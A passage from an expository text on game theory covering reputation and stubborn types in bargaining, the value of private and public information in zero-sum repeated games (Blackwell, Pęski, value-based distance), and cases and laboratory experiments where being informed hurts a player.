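Stubborn types never concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely that player is to be stubborn. If this probability grows at a rate of 2, it increases by a factor of e^(2t) over a time t. Player 1's probability would rise from 0.1 to 1 at time ln(10)/2, or about 1.15, and player 2's would rise from 0.01 to 1 at time ln(100)/2, or about 2.30.

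The two players' probabilities of being the stubborn type must reach 1 at the same moment. If player 1's probability got there first, an ordinary player 2 would see no point in waiting and give in immediately. Player 1 would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before, which contradicts the constant rate of concession.

Player 2 therefore has to catch up by giving in at the start with probability F. If player 2 does not give in, the probability that player 2 is stubborn rises from 0.01 to 0.01/(1 − F). This must equal 0.1, so F = 0.9. If the game continues, both probabilities reach 1 at time 1.15, and only stubborn players are left.

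An ordinary player 1 expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and an ordinary player 2 expects 0.4. If the two players were equally likely to be stubborn, neither would concede at the start, and each ordinary player would expect 0.4. Delay would then reduce their combined payoff by at least 0.2.

### What a moderate demand achieves

A smaller demand strengthens a player's position. Suppose player 2 demands only 0.5, player 1 still demands 0.6, and each is stubborn with probability z. The formula now gives a rate of 4 for player 1 and 5 for player 2, so player 2's reputation grows faster and player 1 concedes at the start with probability 1 − z^(1/5). This probability is 0.75 for z = 0.001, 0.94 for one in a million and more than 0.99 for one in a trillion. Small differences in demands or patience therefore decide the outcome when stubbornness is very unlikely.

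If the players can choose among many demands, each can then secure close to r_j/(r_i + r_j), where r_i is the player's own discount rate and r_j is the opponent's. A player who is twice as impatient as the opponent gets about a third. Ariel Rubinstein found the same division in 1982 for players who know everything about each other and take turns making frequent offers. In Abreu and Gul's model, the order and frequency of offers hardly matter. With enough possible demands, delay disappears as stubbornness becomes less likely.

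The result depends on which stubborn types are possible. Abreu and Gul give an example of a type who demands a share but would secretly accept anything above 80% of it. An opponent might then make a lower offer without giving in completely, and the details of the bargaining procedure could matter again. Wolitzky describes a guarantee that assumes only that the opponent plays a best response. If the opponent assigns probability 0.001 to a player being committed, that player can secure about 13% of the total by demanding compensation for delay.

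In laboratory experiments, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, find that people imitate the stubborn types, broadly as the theory predicts. Field studies surveyed by Wolitzky suggest that strikes are more frequent and longer when there is more uncertainty about private information. But bargainers rarely give in completely after a long wait. In both union contracts and detailed records of eBay offers, they compromise more often than a war of attrition would predict, and on eBay many split the difference.

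## What information is worth

We can measure what a piece of information is worth by taking the difference in value between two games that are identical except for who knows it. The table gives player 1's value per round in Games A, B and C at even odds.

| Game | Nobody informed | Player 1 informed, one round | Player 1 informed, long run | Both informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −¼ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
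| B | ¼ | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first column is u(½) and the third is cav u(½). The values in the first and last columns are the same for any number of rounds, because in those cases both players have the same information and neither can learn from the other.

In one round, an informed player 1 plays Top in state a and Bottom in state b. This earns 0 in Game A and ½ in Game B, as before. In Game C it earns an average of 2 in every column. Player 1 cannot do better, because the payoff in the left column is 4 in state a and 0 in state b whichever row player 1 picks.

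If both players know the state, they play the true matrix, as they do after full revelation, and the value is 0 in all three games.

The long-run worth of player 1's information is cav u − u, the third column minus the first. It is ¼ in Game A, 0 in Game B and 1 in Game C. In a single round, the same information is worth ¼, ¼ and 2 respectively.

Announcing the state to both players raises player 1's value by ¼ in Game A, lowers it by ¼ in Game B and leaves it unchanged in Game C. After an announcement the value is the average of u(0) and u(1), so player 1 gains if u(½) lies below that average and loses if it lies above.

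### Can people profit from a secret?

In a five-round Game B, an informed player 1 who always plays the matching row averages 0.1 per round against an alert opponent, less than the ¼ that player 1 could earn without knowing the state. People who cannot help using what they know might therefore be better off not knowing it.

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, tested this with 79 pairs of subjects in Strasbourg. Each pair played one type of game 20 times, for one to five rounds each time. One type was Game B with all payoffs multiplied by ten. In a control group, neither player knew the state. The table shows player 1's average payoffs, converted back to the scale of Game B.

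| Rounds | Informed, theory | Informed, laboratory | Uninformed, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Informed players earned more than uninformed ones at every game length, although the evidence is weaker for games of two and four rounds. They still revealed too much information, since their opponents' choices matched the state more often than the theory predicts.

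Another type was a rescaled Game C, whose theoretical value is 2 for one round and 1 for any longer game. Informed players earned 1.68 in one-round games, 1.48 in two-round games and about 1 in three-round games. Their opponents thus needed a longer game than the theory predicts to limit the advantage.

### Why extra information cannot hurt in a zero-sum game

A private signal gives player 1 new strategies and removes none, because player 1 can always ignore it. Player 2's strategies stay the same. The value is the most that player 1 can guarantee, so the signal cannot lower it.

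This is true even if player 2 knows that player 1 has the signal. In Game B, player 1 can toss a coin to choose between the rows and earn ¼ whatever player 2 does, and so whatever player 2 believes. By the same argument, a private signal for player 2 can never raise the value. A public announcement gives both players new strategies, so it can raise or lower the value.

A signal's worth can depend on what the opponent knows. Suppose only player 2 knows the state in one round of Game A. Player 2 plays Right in state a and Left in state b, which gives player 1 −½. If player 1 also learns the state, the game's value rises to 0, a gain of ½ compared with the ¼ that player 1 gains against an uninformed opponent. In Game B, an informed player 2 holds player 1 to 0 whether or not player 1 knows the state, so learning it is worth nothing to player 1.

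### Blackwell's ordering of signals

In 1953, David Blackwell showed that one signal is at least as good as another for a single decision maker, whatever the decision, exactly when the second can be produced by adding noise to the first, which is called garbling. For example, suppose a report of the state is right with probability 0.9. Someone who reverses it one time in eight, without looking at the state, has a report that is right with probability 0.9 × ⅞ + 0.1 × ⅛ = 0.8. Whoever holds the better report can produce the worse one, and so can do anything that the worse one allows.

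Blackwell also proved the converse: if the second signal is not a garbling of the first, the second is better for some decision. Many pairs of signals therefore can't be ranked. Suppose one signal proves state a half the time when a is the true state and otherwise sends no message, and another does the same for state b. Someone who must be certain of a before acting needs the first signal, and someone who must be certain of b needs the second.

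In *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) extend this result to long games in which only player 1 receives a signal about the state. One signal is at least as good for player 1 as another in all such games exactly when it is more informative in Blackwell's sense.

One can calculate the long-run value by treating player 1's possible signals as the states. Player 1 can then split player 2's belief, but only as far as player 1's own information allows. Suppose the odds in Game C are even, player 1 has a report that is right with probability r, and neither player sees the payoffs during play. Player 1 can then move player 2's belief anywhere between 1 − r and r.

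| Probability that the report is right | Value of one round | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the report's accuracy is at most ¾, player 1 can act on it in every round and lose nothing by revealing it. Above ¾, a more accurate report helps in a single round but not in a long game, because player 1 would not want player 2's belief to go past ¾. With an accuracy of 0.8, player 1 garbles the report by following it with probability 11/12 and doing the opposite otherwise, then repeats the chosen row. In Game A, player 1 reveals the whole report, and the long-run value is −r(1 − r), which rises until the report is perfect.

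### Pęski's comparison for two players

When both players receive signals, a comparison has to cover the whole information structure, which is the probability of each combination of state, player 1's signal and player 2's signal. Marcin Pęski found the two-player version of Blackwell's test in 2008. Structure U is at least as good for player 1 as structure V in every zero-sum game exactly when some garbling of player 1's signal in U gives the same structure as some garbling of player 2's signal in V.

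One direction follows from the previous argument. Garbling player 1's signal cannot help player 1, so U is at least as good for player 1 as W. Garbling player 2's signal cannot hurt player 1, so W is at least as good as V. The harder direction is that if no such W exists, player 1 does better under V in some game. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) extends the theorem from finite sets of signals to continuous ones, such as temperature measurements.

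If the two players' signals are independent given the state, Pęski's condition reduces to two Blackwell comparisons. Player 1's signal must be at least as informative in U as in V, and player 2's must be at least as informative in V as in U.

Player 1 can profit from a signal that is independent of the state if it is related to player 2's signal. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2019), in *Value-Based Distance Between the Information Structures*, give an example in which the state and player 1's signal are two independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. Player 2's signal equals their common value if they agree, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability if they differ. It therefore matches the state with probability 3/4, and player 1's signal with the same probability.

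Player 1 can use this in the following game. Player 2 has to name the state and gives player 1 two points for a mistake. At the same time, player 1 guesses which number player 2 will name, and wins one more point if the guess is right. Player 2 does best to name the number in their signal, and loses ½ point on average through mistakes. Without a signal, player 1 guesses right half the time, so the value is 1. With the signal, player 1 guesses right three quarters of the time, and the value rises to 1¼.

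### Which values are possible

Suppose an economist can see how a game's value changes with the players' information but cannot see the payoffs. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, ask which patterns the economist could see in a one-round zero-sum game. They consider signals that show which group of states contains the true state.

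If both players receive the same signal, it divides the states into groups, and the players then play a separate game for each group. The value must therefore be a sum with one term for each group. For example, suppose there are four states and the signal tells the players whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. If the signal also separates state 1 from state 2, the value changes by the same amount whether or not the signal separates 3 from 4. Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that there is no other restriction, so additional public information can help or hurt player 1 by any amount that fits this rule.

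If only player 1 receives the signal, the rule for sums no longer applies. Player 2 does not know which group of states player 1 has seen, so player 2 has to choose one mix of columns for all of them. Separating state 1 from state 2 can therefore be worth more or less if player 1 can also separate state 3 from state 4. The only restriction is that a finer signal never lowers the value. The same is true of long-run values in repeated games with one-sided information.

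De Meyer, Lehrer and Rosenberg (2010), in *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, study games in which both players receive signals. They show that two properties characterize how the value of a game can depend on the players' information. Each player gains from knowing more, in Blackwell's sense, and the value satisfies a form of concavity. Suppose a coin toss that player 2 cannot see decides which of two sources player 1 consults. The value is at least the average of the values with each source, because player 2 must use one strategy against both. The result covers players who learn about independent parts of the state, and the paper leaves open the case of related parts.

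### The distance between information structures

Pęski's theorem ranks some pairs of information structures but does not measure how much the difference matters. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault define the value-based distance between two structures as the most that replacing one with the other can change the value of a one-round zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1.

Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, player 2 has no information about it, and player 1's signal improves from 80% to 90% accuracy. If player 1 wins 1 for guessing the state correctly and loses 1 otherwise, the value of the game rises from 0.6 to 0.8. This is the largest gain possible in any game with payoffs between -1 and 1. When the players' signals are independent given the state and only player 1's signal changes, the largest gain always occurs in a game where player 2's actions don't affect the payoff.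 In such a game, the expected payoff of any action changes by at most 0.2 when player 1's belief moves from 0.8 to 0.9.

Gensbittel and colleagues prove that the most player 1 can gain by moving from U to V equals the smallest total difference in probabilities between U and V that remains after garbling player 1's signal in U and player 2's signal in V. Computers can solve this minimisation efficiently, whereas finding the distance by searching through all games would generally be impractical. The formula also implies the harder half of Pęski's theorem, because if some difference remains under every garbling, player 1 gains by moving from U to V in at least one game.

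One example concerns information that the players hold only jointly. Chance draws a number from 0 to 99 and shows it to player 1. Player 2 sees the same number if the state is 0, and the next higher number if the state is 1. If the players compared their numbers, they would know the state. From their own numbers, player 1 learns nothing about the state, and player 2 learns it only after seeing 0 or 100, which happens one time in a hundred.

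These signals are at most 0.02 away from no information. If player 1 ignores its signal and plays as if neither player knew anything, player 2 can hardly exploit this, because player 2's signal almost never reveals anything about the state. Player 2 can also ignore its signal without player 1 being able to exploit it. Opponents in a zero-sum game have no reason to pool what they know, so information that is useful only when pooled is worth nothing to them.

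Gensbittel and colleagues show that beliefs about beliefs can matter in zero-sum games. They construct a chain of random numbers whose first number is related to the state. Player 1 sees the numbers in the first n odd positions, and player 2 sees those in the first n even positions. Both players learn more as n grows, but any two of the resulting information structures stay at least a fixed distance apart, so there are always games in which the new numbers matter.

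A single decision maker's value always converges as they receive more signals. The example gives a negative answer to the last open question of the three that Jean-François Mertens posed in 1986. A positive answer would have provided a general way to prove that the values of long games converge.

### How being informed can hurt

In games that are not zero-sum, having information can make a player worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give an example from Bassan and co-authors. A card is red or black with equal probability. Player 1 names a colour aloud, and then player 2 names one. If they name the same colour, each gets 2. Otherwise, the one who is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

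If nobody has seen the card, player 2 names the other colour, because this earns an average of 3 instead of 2. Player 1 also gets 3 on average.

Now suppose player 1 has seen the card and player 2 knows this. If there were any chance that player 2 would name the other colour, player 1 would do best to name the true one, and then player 2 would do best to copy player 1. So in every equilibrium player 2 copies player 1 and each gets 2, which is 1 less than player 1 gets without seeing the card.

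| Who has seen the card | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| Player 1, and player 2 knows it | 2 | 2 |
| Player 1, and player 2 thinks nobody has | 6 | 0 |
| Player 2, and player 1 knows it | 1 | 4 |
| Both, and both know it | 2 | 2 |

The second and third rows differ only in what player 2 knows about player 1. If player 2 suspects nothing, seeing the card doubles player 1's payoff. The loss therefore comes from player 2 knowing that player 1 is informed. Ignoring the card and naming a colour at random would not help player 1, because player 2 would copy the colour anyway.

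In a zero-sum game, player 1 can always use a strategy that guarantees the old value. Here, player 1's payoff of 3 depended on player 2 wanting to name a different colour, so it was never guaranteed. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) shows that information can help everyone, only the player who receives it, only the other player, or nobody. Zero-sum games are the only class in which these effects don't occur, and only if the players share the same prior beliefs.

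*Positive value of information in games* (Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues, 2003) finds that more information is good for every player when a single outcome is best for all of them at once. Whenever a set of possible payoffs has no such outcome, there is a game with those payoffs in which some player prefers to have less information.

An outsider can profit from these effects. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies which outcomes someone can bring about by passing on information that matters to the players of a game, without taking part in it. In the card game, player 1 would pay up to 3 to look at the card without player 2 suspecting it. Each player would pay up to 1 to stop the outsider from announcing the colour.

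### Neyman's reply

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that such examples compare equilibria of two different games. In the card game, the first two rows of the table differ both in what player 1 knows about the card and in what player 2 knows about player 1. Neyman argues that the two situations should be compared within one larger game that contains both. He proves that in such a game, a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

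Suppose player 1 sees the card with probability 0.1, and player 2 knows this probability but not whether player 1 saw the card. In one equilibrium, player 1 names the true colour after seeing the card and otherwise picks a colour by tossing a coin. Player 1 is then right with probability 0.55. Player 2 earns 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 on average by naming the other colour and 2 by copying, so player 2 names the other colour. Player 1 earns 6 after seeing the card and 3 on average otherwise.

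If the probability that player 1 has seen the card is 0.9 instead, the colour that player 1 names is right with probability 0.95, and player 2 copies it. Player 1 then earns 2 whether or not they have seen the card. An uninformed player 1 earns 1 less than in the original game because player 2 thinks that player 1 is probably informed.

In both cases, seeing the card does not make player 1 worse off. Player 2 cannot tell whether player 1 has seen it, so player 2 responds the same way either way. An informed player 1 can therefore always play as an uninformed one would and earn the same payoff.

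The two results are compatible. Neyman's theorem shows that information does no harm in itself, but the examples show that a player can lose when the opponent also learns that the player is informed. A player should therefore look at the card if they can do so in secret, but may do better to refuse if the opponent can see the decision.

### Choosing to stay ignorant

A player can also lose by seeing an opponent's move. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, mention games in which moving first is an advantage because the second player will respond to what they see, and the first mover can exploit that response. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, ran an experiment with 254 subjects at the University of Copenhagen to test whether people understand this.

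In one game, two players divide 100 points. Player 1 demands a number of points, and then player 2 does. If the demands add up to at most 100, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. If player 2 sees a demand of 99, the best reply is to ask for 1, so in theory player 1 can take almost everything. If player 1 knows that player 2 will not see the demand, player 1 can't use a high demand to make player 2 ask for less, and an equal split is the natural outcome.

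Each subject kept the same role for 15 periods and met a randomly chosen partner in each. Poulsen and Roos ran four versions of the game:

- With 72 subjects, player 2 decided in advance whether to see the demand, and player 1 was told the decision before making it.
- With 44 subjects, player 2 also decided in advance, but player 1 did not learn the decision.
- With 64 subjects, player 2 decided only after player 1 had made the demand.
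- With 74 subjects, player 2 always saw the demand.

Player 2 chose not to see the demand 70.7% of the time when player 1 knew the decision. The rate rose from below 40% at first to above 85% towards the end. The average rate was 18.2% when player 1 did not know the decision and 11.2% when player 2 decided after the demand.

| | Player 2's average points after not seeing the demand | Player 2's average points after seeing it |
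|---|---|---|
| Player 1 knew the decision | 46.3 | 31.2 |
| Player 1 did not know the decision | 21.4 | 33.7 |
| Player 2 decided after the demand | 25.9 | 34.6 |

Player 2 earned about 15 points more by not seeing the demand when player 1 knew player 2 would not see it, and about 12 points less when player 1 did not know. Player 1 demanded exactly 50 in 89.8% of cases when they knew player 2 would not look, and 63.3 on average when they knew player 2 would look.

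That is far below the 99 that theory predicts, because players who saw a large demand often refused it by asking for more than was left. When player 2 always saw the demand, about 70% of those facing a demand of 80 refused it this way. Looking therefore cost player 2 much less than it would have if player 1 had expected player 2 to accept any demand.

Most subjects chose to see the demand from the start when that was the better choice, but many needed several periods to learn to refuse the information when it was not. Subjects who had earned more after not looking were more likely to refuse again, which suggests that they learned partly from experience rather than working out the answer in advance.

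The information in this experiment was about a hidden move. Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, ran a similar test with a hidden state. They showed each pair of subjects two possible games and let each subject choose whether to learn, at no cost, which one they were playing. The partner learned of this choice before play began. Subjects recognised that giving up the information could lead their partner to cooperate more, and their choices were consistent with the theory's predictions for rational players.
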